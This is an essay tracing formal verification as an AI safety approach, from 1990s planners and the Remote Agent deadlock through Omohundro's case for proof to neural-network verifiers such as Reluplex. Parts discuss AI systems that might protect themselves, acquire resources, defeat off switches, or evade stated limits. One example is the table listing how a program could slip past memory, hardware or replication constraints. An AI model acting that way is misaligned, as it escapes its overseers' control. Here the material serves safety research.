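DeCoste proposed two separate controllers. A *quality controller* would pursue the system's goals, while a *safety controller* would intervene only to prevent disasters. With the safety controller in place, the quality controller could be fairly short-sighted. Elektra had a similar division between its main channel and its safety bag, and engineers later used it in runtime shields for learned controllers. DeCoste recognised that the approach has limits. A safety controller may keep an aircraft able to land, but it cannot stop the aircraft from landing to refuel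 so often that the airline loses money.

This was still a proposal in 1991, and waiting as it recommends is risky unless the controller can determine how much time is left. DeCoste relied on qualitative simulation, which tracks whether a pressure is rising or falling and often predicts several possible futures. Engineers can guarantee that a controller will act in time only if they know how soon the disaster could happen and how long the response could take.

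### Acting before the shortest time to failure

Jones and Rodd had made expert systems meet deadlines by compiling their rules into a fixed procedure. CIRCA, a system developed at the University of Michigan, instead separated planning from control (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995, *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*). Its planner could take as long as it needed, while a much simpler component ran a fixed cycle of reactions that the planner had already proved safe. This cycle would keep the machine safe until the next plan was ready.

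The planner represents the world as a graph of states. Each state describes the relevant facts at one moment, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding something, and one state represents failure. Three kinds of transition connect the states. *Events*, such as an alarm light coming on, can happen at any time and take effect instantly. *Temporal transitions*, such as an unanswered alarm leading to failure, take at least some minimum time. *Actions* are what the controller does.

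A plan is safe if the world cannot reach the failure state from any initial state. No controller can react in time to an event that can lead directly to failure, so the planner must keep the world out of any state where that event could happen. A temporal transition may leave the controller time to react. If the planner can find an action that will always happen first, the transition can never occur, so the planner removes it from the graph, along with any states the world can no longer reach. The planner ignores probabilities because the plan must cover every possible event, however unlikely.

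The planner writes its reactions as *test-action pairs*. Each pair includes the longest time the test and the action can each take, and a limit on how long the controller may wait before running the pair again. In one example, the controller tests whether a robot arm is holding a rectangular part and, if so, puts it in a box. The test takes up to 0.2 seconds and the action up to 2.5 seconds, and the controller must run the pair at least once every 11.2 seconds.

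The same robot also has to respond to an emergency light by pushing a button within 30 seconds. Pushing the button takes up to 3.5 seconds. Suppose that the test for the light takes up to 0.5 seconds, and that the controller starts the test every P seconds. In the worst case, the light comes on just after the test has read the sensor. The controller then misses it and has to wait until the next test, so the longest possible delay before it has pushed the button is

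P + 0.5 + 3.5 = P + 4 seconds.

If the controller checks every P seconds, its longest response time is P + 4 seconds. This must be less than 30 seconds, so P must be less than 26. A controller that checks every 20 seconds will respond within 24 seconds, but one that checks every 27 seconds could take 31.

If the arm is moving a part when the light comes on, it first has to stop and put the part down, which uses some of the 30 seconds. If stopping takes up to 8 seconds, including the wait for its turn in the cycle, 22 seconds remain for the other two actions. In general, the waiting and running times of all the actions must add up to less than the deadline.

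The planner also rejects plans in which actions lead back to an earlier state without anything else happening. For example, such a plan might tell the arm to stop and then immediately start moving again. Each time the arm returned to the earlier state, the model would allow another 30 seconds, even though the real time was running out.

### Fitting the reactions into one schedule

Even if each reaction is fast enough by itself, the controller may not have time for all of them. CIRCA's controller could run only one reaction at a time and could not interrupt it, so a separate scheduler had to fit them into a repeating cycle.

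Musliner and colleagues give the example of two reactions, A and B, which take 10 and 100 milliseconds. Both must finish, one after the other, within 500 milliseconds of an event. Subtracting the running times leaves 390 milliseconds for waiting. If the planner divides this in proportion to the running times, A has to run about every 35 milliseconds, which is impossible because B occupies the controller for 100 milliseconds whenever it runs.

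The planner therefore first gives each reaction 100 milliseconds, then divides the remaining 190 in proportion. A now has to run at least every 117 milliseconds and B every 272. Alternating them runs each one every 110 milliseconds, which meets both limits. The longest possible response takes (110 + 10) + (110 + 100) = 330 milliseconds, within the 500 allowed.

If the scheduler fails, the planner goes back and tries different actions or sensors. If nothing works, it can change the task, perhaps by slowing down a conveyor belt. It can also accept worse performance. Musliner (1993), in *CIRCA*, gives the example of parts that arrive too fast for the robot to pack carefully, so it stacks them on a table for the time being.

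As a last resort, CIRCA can leave some reactions out of the guaranteed schedule and run them only when there is time to spare. These may include reactions that prevent a failure, so the machine can operate without a proof that it is safe. The planner can detect this before the plan starts, so an engineer who did not want to accept the risk could keep the machine switched off.

### What the robots demonstrated

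An early version of CIRCA steered a Hero 2000 robot through the corridors of a university building. Musliner, Durfee and Shin write in *Integrating Intelligence and Real-Time Control into Manufacturing Systems* that the system guaranteed the robot would react in time to avoid collisions while a slower search worked out the route.

The next version controlled a simulated Puma robot arm that packed parts from a conveyor belt into a box. Dropping a part off the end of the belt counted as a failure, since it might be fragile or explosive. If a part had an unfamiliar shape, the arm put it on a table while the planner worked out how to pack it, and if the table filled up, the controller had to stop the belt. One version of the task had more than 5,100 possible states. The planner had to generate only 330 of them, because each action it chose made many other states unreachable, and the finished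 plan kept the arm within 158 states.

This showed that the planner could find and prove a plan for a modest factory task, but not that a real machine would meet its deadlines, because the arm was simulated and the controller ran on UNIX, which could not strictly enforce the timing. Musliner and colleagues were moving the controller to an operating system that could.

The proof also depended heavily on the model. To save time, the planner removed any test that the model made unnecessary. The controller would originally have had to check eleven facts before pushing the emergency button. The planner reduced these to two: whether there was an emergency and whether the gripper was free. It removed the check that the robot was free to move, although the action required this, because the two remaining checks were enough to identify the right states. If the real world entered a state the model had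 ruled out, the controller might push the button at the wrong time because the planner had removed the test that could have prevented this.

The controller must also be able to rely on a sensor reading until the action is complete. Musliner and colleagues imagine a system that checks that a building is empty before blowing it up, but somebody might walk in just after the check. One solution is to put the sensors in a ring around the building. If the explosion happens at most one second after the check, and nobody can run faster than 10 metres a second, a ring 10 metres from the walls is far enough. The system's builders would have to prove that limit on running speed as well as properties of the program.

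### Checking a plan again after the agent has learned

CIRCA could make new plans, but it still worked from a description of the world that people had written. In 2000 Ken Frith told the York mailing list that he saw no way to apply proofs to systems that keep learning. That year, in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a way to do this for one kind of agent. She described it as a response to Weld and Etzioni's appeal for safe agents.

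In Gordon's scheme, an agent's plan consists of a finite number of states. Each state specifies which actions the agent may take, and the next state depends on what the agent and its partners do. Engineers verify the plan by model checking before deploying the agent. Whenever the agent changes its plan by learning, it checks the plan again before using it. If the new plan fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or repair the plan, though Gordon left repair to future research.

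Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and hands them to the second, which delivers them to the lander. The lander sends data to Earth. She considers *invariance* properties, which require that something never happens, such as the second rover delivering while the lander is transmitting, and *response* properties, which require that one event is always followed eventually by another. For instance, if the first rover delivers something, the lander must eventually receive something. This response property sets no deadline, so a lander that received something ten years later would satisfy it but fail CIRCA's kind of test.

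Some changes to a plan need no new check. Suppose the transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. It can still pause instead, so it doesn't get stuck. The new plan allows only sequences of actions that the old plan also allowed, and the model checker has already shown that all of those have the required properties.

Changes that allow new sequences can break a property. For example, the lander may learn to transmit while in the state for receiving samples. The second rover may be delivering at that moment, and the invariance property forbids transmitting during a delivery. Gordon proved that some kinds of learning always preserve a given class of properties, and gave counterexamples for others. The agent has to check the plan again after any learning of a kind that has a counterexample.

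Such checks can be slow because the number of combined states multiplies with each added agent, as it does with the water tanks. Gordon therefore developed methods that recheck only the parts of the plan that a change could affect. In her tests, one of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again, though that ratio partly reflects how slow the full check was. An agent that has to respond quickly may be able to use a method like this when a full check would be too slow.

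An engineer could enforce a simple prohibition by blocking the forbidden action while the agent is running. Gordon pointed out that this would not show whether the rest of the plan still worked well without that action. A verified plan also leaves the agent free to choose among the permitted actions, and the proof covers every choice, as with Rushby and Whitehurst's approximate semantics.

This answers Frith only for agents whose plans have this form. A neural network does not come with a short list of states and permitted actions. Gordon also takes the properties as given. She mentions "Never delete a user's file" as one way to make Asimov's law specific enough to test, but someone would still have to notice that this rule allows an agent to empty the file.

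### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft about 96 million kilometres from Earth. One part of the program made plans, a second part, the Executive, carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had used the model checker SPIN to analyse the Executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe what they found and what happened next in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

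The Executive ran many tasks at once, and they could conflict. For example, one task might need a camera on while another tried to turn it off. To prevent this, a task had to lock any condition it depended on. Whenever something changed, a separate process called the daemon compared the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft and intervened if a locked condition had failed.

The researchers checked two properties. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked condition failed, every task that relied on it had to stop. They modelled about 3,000 lines of the program in 500 lines of SPIN's language, leaving out most details that did not affect the locks. Modelling took about twelve person-weeks and verification about one week. Each version of the model typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, which SPIN searched in at most about 20 seconds.

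They found five errors. One could prevent a task from releasing a lock, three could leave a task running after its conditions had failed, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The programmers said that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise, and that one error revealed a major design flaw.

One error was in the way the daemon went to sleep:

1. The daemon checks whether anything has changed since it last looked. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep.
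2. Before it falls asleep, something changes, and another process sends a signal to wake it.
3. The daemon is still awake, so the signal has no effect. It then goes to sleep and misses the change.

The researchers recommended making the check and the going to sleep a single step that no other process could interrupt.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. the next day it had achieved 70 percent of the experiment's objectives, but the ground team noticed that it had not carried out a command. The Executive was stuck because two of its processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. One had missed a signal that arrived after the check but before the process went to sleep, exactly as in the daemon two years earlier.

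The error was in a different part of the program, written after the first verification ended. More than 300 hours of testing on the ground did not reveal it, because it appeared only if the signal arrived during a very short interval. A model checker tries every order in which the processes can take their steps, so it finds unlikely orders as easily as common ones.

The ground team found the cause by the afternoon of 18 May and completed the remaining objectives that Friday in a new six-hour run. They wrote a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and the problem was very unlikely to recur. The spacecraft was never in much danger, because its designers had made sure that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could switch the Remote Agent off.

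The Ames researchers used the failure to test their methods. They received the program's code on Friday, without being told the cause, and gave themselves the weekend to find the error. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group wrote a small model of these lines in Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN. By Sunday morning, SPIN had found the deadlock.

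People did much of this work. The researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. SPIN confirmed their suspicion and showed how the deadlock could occur. They also had to simplify the code by hand. For instance, the program counted signals without limit, which gives a model checker infinitely many states to search, so they reset the counter to zero after every third signal. Havelund and colleagues admit they had not proved that this change would preserve errors. They later built a tool that replaced the counters with simple facts, such as whether two counts were equal, and used a theorem prover to ensure that the simplified program still covered everything the original could do.

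The researchers did not try to prove in either effort that the Remote Agent would make good plans. The first effort was a feasibility study, and the properties it covered concerned locks and signals, which cause problems in ordinary software too. The researchers also lacked the staff to verify the whole program, so they did not check the code that programmers wrote later.

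## Proof as the safeguard for advanced AI, 2008 to 2015

Most designs of the 1990s had some outside safeguard, such as the off switch for the Remote Agent, a doctor who could ignore a system's advice, or a checker that could block a command. In about 2008, a few researchers began to ask what would happen if a machine was better than people at planning and programming and could get around these safeguards. Some answered that people should have a proof that such a machine was safe before turning it on.

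### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of worries about the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, following the model of the 1975 meeting there on the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

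One subgroup considered the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better and better machines until people are far behind. Its members were mostly sceptical, but they thought more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex computer system might do would be valuable. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later he thought many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

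At least three people at the panel's meeting had already worked on how to keep agents within stated limits, giving the panel a direct link with the 1990s. Oren Etzioni had co-written the softbot paper. Diana Spears had published her work on rechecking plans under the name Diana Gordon. Milind Tambe had co-written a reply to Weld and Etzioni in 2002.

### "AI safety engineering"

In October 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a paper in Thessaloniki called "Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach". He and Joshua Fox (not the John Fox of the London group) expanded it into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. In it they complained that most writers on machine ethics merely argued about which school of moral philosophy to program into robots, and they called for an engineering discipline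 instead.

They also thought that a machine more intelligent than the people who wrote its rules could probably find a way around any of them. It would need safe goals from the beginning, and would have to keep them while redesigning itself thousands of times. Their "grand challenge" was for every generation of such a machine to prove, in a form outsiders could check, that it and any upgrade were safe. Yampolskiy himself later argued that nobody could meet such demands.

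This is a much bigger task than the engineers of the 1990s took on. Elektra's designers accepted that the main channel might make mistakes and relied on a simpler checker to catch them. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted a guarantee about the main channel itself, including its goals.

Their case against rules is a little too quick. In Weld and Etzioni's planner, the constraints are part of how the program chooses its actions, so it has no separate goal of getting around them. However, a better planner will find more plans that obey the constraints and still do damage, such as emptying files instead of deleting them. It will also find more ways to satisfy a badly stated goal, so replacing rules with goals does not remove this problem.

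Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that one bug would void the guarantee, that a hardware fault could introduce an error after the design was finished, and that nobody could yet prove that a machine would preserve its goals. As a stopgap, they suggested confining the machine and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist who had devised two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, could ask which to test first. Because the scientist devised both cures, a bad answer would at worst cause a three-year delay.

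Yampolskiy has claimed to have coined the term "AI safety". He can fairly claim to have named and promoted a discipline, since he and Joshua Fox explicitly introduced "AI safety engineering" as the name of a new field, but his claim to the shorter phrase is much weaker. He was probably early in using "safety" as a label for this research, because his own paper is the only work in his and Fox's reference list with the word in its title. But he and Fox also mention common themes in "AI safety research" as if such research already existed, and say that work in the area had begun, citing Spears's papers from 1998 onwards. Rodd had also asked about "safe AI" in 1994.

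The two men cited earlier work by Weld and Etzioni and by Spears, as well as Tambe's reply, but nothing by Rodd, Rushby, John Fox or anyone else who had tried to make expert systems safe.

### Omohundro's argument for proof

Steve Omohundro reached a similar position from a background in ordinary formal methods. He had studied in 1977 with John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, and had worked on many proofs about programs. His article *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) argues that military and economic competition will push designers to build systems that act more or less rationally. Omohundro thought such systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient, whatever their goals. A chess program, for example, could win more games if it had more computers, and could not win any if it were switched off.

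The following year, Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, set out why this danger called for proof:

1. Future intelligent systems could cause great harm.
2. Because the risk is so large, responsible builders must be very convinced that a system is safe, as well as building one that is.
3. Before deploying it, they should therefore have a very convincing argument for its safety.
4. If that argument is rigorously correct, it is a mathematical proof.

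He admitted that this would be hard, but called it "the only path that appears to be open to us".

The first step requires only that the harm could happen, so it is fairly easy to accept. How likely the harm is depends on the system. For example, a softbot that stops as soon as disk use falls below 90 percent has little reason to acquire another computer. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, treated the question as open and called for research into when acquiring resources is the best strategy.

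The second and third steps follow normal safety practice, which requires stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. Omohundro gives the example of an AI that learns human morality by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. It might be safe, but he does not see how anyone could become confident enough to deploy it. He does not say how much confidence is enough. The required level should also depend on the harm caused by waiting, which could be great if the system would save lives.

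The argument goes wrong between the third step and the fourth. An argument can be very convincing without being rigorous in the mathematician's sense. For example, nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, though nobody has derived it as a theorem. If "rigorously correct" means that every step follows by logic from stated premises, then the fourth step is true by definition, but the first three steps do not show that a safety argument must be rigorous in that sense.

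### Can a proof be about the physical world?

It can, if some of its premises are about the physical world too, like the assumption that the water tank never rises by more than one level in a step. Russell and colleagues describe what a proof about an AI system would establish: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. Harm can still happen if φ is false, if the proof contains a mistake, or if the system does harm while satisfying ψ. So

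P(harm) ≤ P(φ is false) + P(the proof is wrong) + P(harm although ψ holds).

Suppose the chance of an error in a machine-checked proof is one in a million, the chance that an assumption fails is one in a thousand, and the chance of harm that the requirements do not rule out is one in a hundred. The total risk is about 1.1 percent. Making the proof perfect would lower that by only 0.0001 percentage points. To reduce the risk substantially, the builders would need more evidence about the system's surroundings and a better account of what they want.

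A proof can therefore be a valuable part of a safety argument, because it removes one source of doubt almost completely. But it cannot be the whole argument. Fetzer made roughly this point about ordinary programs in 1988.

Butler and Finelli's case against relying on tests gives some support to Omohundro's claim that there is no alternative to proof, although they had also said that experiments could not show that proof works either. But engineers could also rely on isolation or an independent off switch. Omohundro would presumably reply that a machine inclined to protect itself might defeat both. That is a serious objection if the first step of his argument is right.

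Omohundro pointed to verified chips, compilers, cryptographic protocols and operating systems as evidence that proof works. Intel had begun to verify its hardware after a fault in the Pentium's division circuit cost it $475 million. These are real successes, but "does no harm", unlike division, has no exact definition.

### The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) and later writings, Omohundro proposed a sequence of systems, each more powerful and flexible than the last, with high and provable confidence in safety at each stage. He did not suggest proving a superhuman machine safe in one attempt.

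The systems in the early stages would be highly constrained, so that their safety properties would be simple to specify. Omohundro lists four such properties in plain English. Each has an obvious formal version, but the obvious version leaves a gap:

| Property | A possible formal version | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | If the program is running on device d, then d is on the approved list. | The program sends instructions to other software on an unapproved device. |
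| Use no more than the allocated resources | The memory in use is at most M in every reachable state. | The program persuades somebody to run a calculation for it elsewhere. |
| Do not self-improve in uncontrolled ways | The program's code is the same in every reachable state as at the start. | The program learns new rules and stores them as data, as an expert system could. |
| Do not replicate | At most one copy of the program is running in every reachable state. | The program writes a slightly different program that does the same job. |

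The memory limit is a good example of why these early properties are attractive. Let m(s) be the memory that the program holds in state s. The property is

for every reachable state s, m(s) ≤ M.

Suppose the program can get memory only by requesting it from the operating system, which grants k more units only if m(s) + k ≤ M. The program starts with at most M units, a granted request never takes it above M, and releasing memory only reduces the amount. The limit is therefore an invariant, like the one for the water tank.

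This proof holds however intelligent the program is, because it does not depend on what the program does with its memory. It still relies on the operating system and the hardware. Russell and colleagues mention seL4, an operating system core that its developers had mathematically checked against a formal specification, as the kind of foundation engineers could build on.

At the next stage, people would use the systems they trusted to help build better ones. Omohundro expected intelligent systems to be very helpful in creating precise, verified software and hardware. This is plausible for the proofs themselves, because finding a proof may take great ingenuity but checking it takes almost none. People can therefore accept a proof from a program they do not trust if it passes a small checker they do trust. However, a checker cannot determine whether a proposed specification captures what they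 want.

That problem becomes severe at the stage where systems act directly in the world. Omohundro acknowledged that the safety properties of these systems were harder to specify, and said he would present approaches later. In 2015, his strategy was most detailed for the systems that posed the least danger. He returned to the argument with Max Tegmark in 2023.

Proving one system safe does not stop other people from building unsafe ones, so Omohundro said that future computing infrastructure must also protect against harmful autonomous systems.

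Omohundro's 2015 essay traces formal methods from Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 to McCarthy and Automath, a proof-checking system of 1967. It does not mention the safety work of the 1990s. Omohundro seems to have returned to the same mathematics as the engineers who did that work, without drawing on their attempts to apply it to AI.

### The research priorities of 2015

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted their article with help from attendees of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. It became the basis of an open letter with nearly 7,000 signatures. The article covers law and economics as well as computer science, and divides the technical work on robust AI into four parts. *Verification* concerns whether engineers built the system right, *validity* whether they built the right system, *security* how to keep out attackers, and *control* how people can correct the system once it is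 running. The difference between verification and validity resembles the RED project's distinction between intrinsic and consequential safety.

Russell and colleagues quote Weld and Etzioni's warning that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. They also cite Spears and a robotics paper by Alan Winfield, who had earlier worked with Harper on stability proofs. They do not mention RED, Rodd or Rushby. Like Yampolskiy, they drew on the 1990s research on agents and robots but not on the work on expert systems.

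Russell and colleagues thought that engineers should be able to verify the design of an AI system as well as the software beneath it, especially if the system consisted of separate components whose guarantees could be combined. One obstacle is that designers only partly know the surroundings in which a robot will work. They suggested proving that the system acts correctly given what it knows. For example, engineers might prove that a car brakes whenever its vision system reports a pedestrian. This proof is useful, but it would still hold if the vision system mistook a pedestrian for a shadow and the car failed to brake.

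Systems that learn are harder to verify. Statisticians can sometimes show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases. In a simple textbook version, a program chooses one of N possible rules that fits all its training examples. The number of examples it needs for the guarantee is at most

(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If 1,000 yes-or-no settings determine the rule, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With ε and δ both set to one in a million, the formula gives about 707 million examples. The examples must be independent of each other and come from the same source as the future cases, but a robot that moves to a new city rarely meets these conditions. Russell and colleagues considered such conditions somewhat unrealistic and the required numbers of examples prohibitive.

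### A machine that approves its successor

Self-improving machines raise a further problem. Suppose a machine acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is about to build a more capable successor that will follow the same policy. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will find actions that the first machine has not. The first machine therefore needs a general proof that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

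An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that every action is safe, so the machine must at least show that T is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot approve its successor in this way, even if the successor is safe.

The first machine's designers could give it a stronger system that can prove T consistent, and give T to its successor. That successor then needs a weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before. This is hard to reconcile with Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's demand for safety over thousands of generations. Russell and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome the problem.

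Gordon's learning agents checked each new plan against the same list of properties, so they never had to decide whether another agent's proofs were trustworthy. But this worked because a model checker could search the whole plan, and nobody expects that to be possible for a machine more capable than its designers.

### Which grants used formal methods

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, ran a grants competition to support the research priorities. According to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Verification was first on the list of computer science topics, but only about four projects clearly used formal methods.

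One plan was to build simple agents in a theorem prover to study partial solutions to the successor problem. These solutions were hard to try out because existing provers had little support for reasoning about themselves.

Another project aimed to write programs that update probabilities given new evidence, with machine-checked proofs that the programs obeyed the laws of probability. Its proposers argued that bugs in AI software are often hard to notice, because a mistake may only make the answers slightly worse. The proofs would find such mistakes, but would not show that the probabilities supplied to the program were realistic.

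A third project aimed to develop methods for estimating probabilities with "certificates" of accuracy. Fast methods usually give an estimate without a guarantee. A certificate might establish, for example, that the chance of a pedestrian stepping into the road is between 2 and 4 percent, assuming the model is right.

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues worked on KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for machines in which a program controls continuous movement. A typical problem is a car at speed v, at distance x from an obstacle, with brakes that slow it at a rate b. It can stop in time if

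v² ≤ 2bx.

While the car brakes, v falls at the rate b and x falls at the rate v, so the difference v² − 2bx changes at the rate

−2bv + 2bv = 0.

If the condition holds when braking starts, it therefore holds until the car stops. At 20 metres per second, with b at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the controller must start braking while it still has that much room. If rain reduces b to 4, the car needs 50 metres, and the proof no longer applies.

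Daniel Weld's name appears among the programme's results. One of the funded projects was about planners that cannot tell good side effects from harmful ones, the subject of his 1994 paper with Etzioni.

The Swiss laboratory IDSIA, which also received a grant, objected to relying on proof. It argued that proofs rest on idealised assumptions, that Gödel-style obstacles make self-improving systems lose trust in their successors, and that finding provably safe improvements takes enormous foresight or searching. It proposed systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. This avoids the logical obstacle, but it relies on testing a system that keeps changing, which had worried Frith in 2000. A change that causes a disaster may also be impossible to reverse.

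None of the projects aimed to prove anything about a trained neural network, although Russell and colleagues cited a few earlier attempts to do so. One project studied networks that recognise objects in pictures. According to its proposal, changes too small for people to see could sharply increase a network's error rate. The researchers planned to estimate when the network's answers deserved confidence.

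## Proving properties of neural networks, 2016 to 2026

Formal verification had always started with something people had designed. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the usual case, a program or an abstract model of a system. But training sets a neural network's weights, and nobody wrote down what each one is for. Morgan and Austin described this problem in 1995, when a network might have a thousand weights. By 2016, networks with millions of weights were recognising pedestrians for experimental cars.

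### Five challenges

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, identified five challenges for anyone who wanted to verify such a system. A car that brakes automatically when its camera detects an obstacle illustrates all of them:

- *Environment modelling.* The engineers need a mathematical description of the road, including people who may or may not step into it.
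- *Formal specification.* They need an exact statement of what the system should do, but nobody can define in logic what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.
- *System modelling.* They need a usable model of the network itself, which may have millions of weights and take an image of 100,000 numbers as its input.
- *Computational engines.* They need tools that can search for proofs and counterexamples at this scale.
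- *Correct-by-construction design.* Ideally they would train the network to satisfy the specification from the start, so that they did not have to find and repair violations afterwards.

Over the next ten years researchers made most progress on the computational engines.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Most of this work concerns networks built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

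Suppose that two sensors measure the same pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, and a small network calculates how far they disagree. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂.

The next component can only handle values up to 1.5, so the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method computes an interval of possible values for each neuron, one layer at a time. Since each input lies between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2, a bound too loose to prove the property.

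This bound is valid but loose. Reaching 2 would require the first sensor to read 1 more than the second and the second to read 1 more than the first, which is impossible. The bound includes this case because the method calculates a separate interval for each unit, without accounting for the fact that both depend on the same inputs.

The looseness disappears if the engineers consider a small enough range of inputs. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The first ReLU is therefore always on and the second always off, and the method puts y between 0.6 and 0.8, which is its exact range.

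For the full range, the engineers can get an exact answer by considering separately whether each ReLU is on or off:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂, at most 1 |
| off | on | x₂ ≥ x₁ | x₂ − x₁, at most 1 |
| on | on | x₁ = x₂ | 0 |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | 0 |

In each case the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value. The largest value over all four cases is 1, so the property holds.

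A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ cases, so one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to check one at a time. A verifier can usually rule out most of them, because fixing a few ReLUs often determines many others. But no known method avoids exponential growth for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody has found a method that is always fast.

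Better bounds can reduce the need for splitting. Between −1 and 1, the graph of a ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because this method keeps track of where each bound came from. Here it finds the exact maximum without considering any cases. In a larger network, its bound is usually higher than the true maximum, so modern verifiers combine it with case analysis. They calculate linear bounds, split a case in two if the bounds are too loose, and recalculate the bounds for each half.

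### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017 Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified neural networks with 300 hidden units. Other dedicated verifiers at the time could handle at most a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

Their networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had been using a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They found that 45 small networks could replace it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs for the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give bad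 advice between the tested points.

Ordinary solvers treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases and soon have too many combinations to check. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it runs, splitting the ReLU into two cases only after five repairs. In a trial on eight simple properties with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

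Katz and colleagues then tried ten more realistic properties:

| Property, simplified | Networks | Result | Total time on settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit. | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
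| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties). | 42 for each | all proved | 11 hours |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties). | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out | 100 hours |

The two kinds of refutation had different causes. The 35 networks in the second row broke the rule because they tended to repeat their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn and the other aircraft was now far away. The researchers later decided this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. In the last row, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested a discrepancy, and the researchers expected to fix it by retraining.

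They also tested *local robustness*, which means that changing a given input by up to a certain amount does not alter the advice. This property does not require a definition of good advice, and it became the most common one in later work. One weakness is that a network that always gives the same bad advice is perfectly robust.

Reluplex's proofs could still be wrong, because it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but did not guarantee that they would never affect an answer.

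### What verifiers could do by 2026

Since 2020 an annual competition has compared verifiers on the same networks and properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

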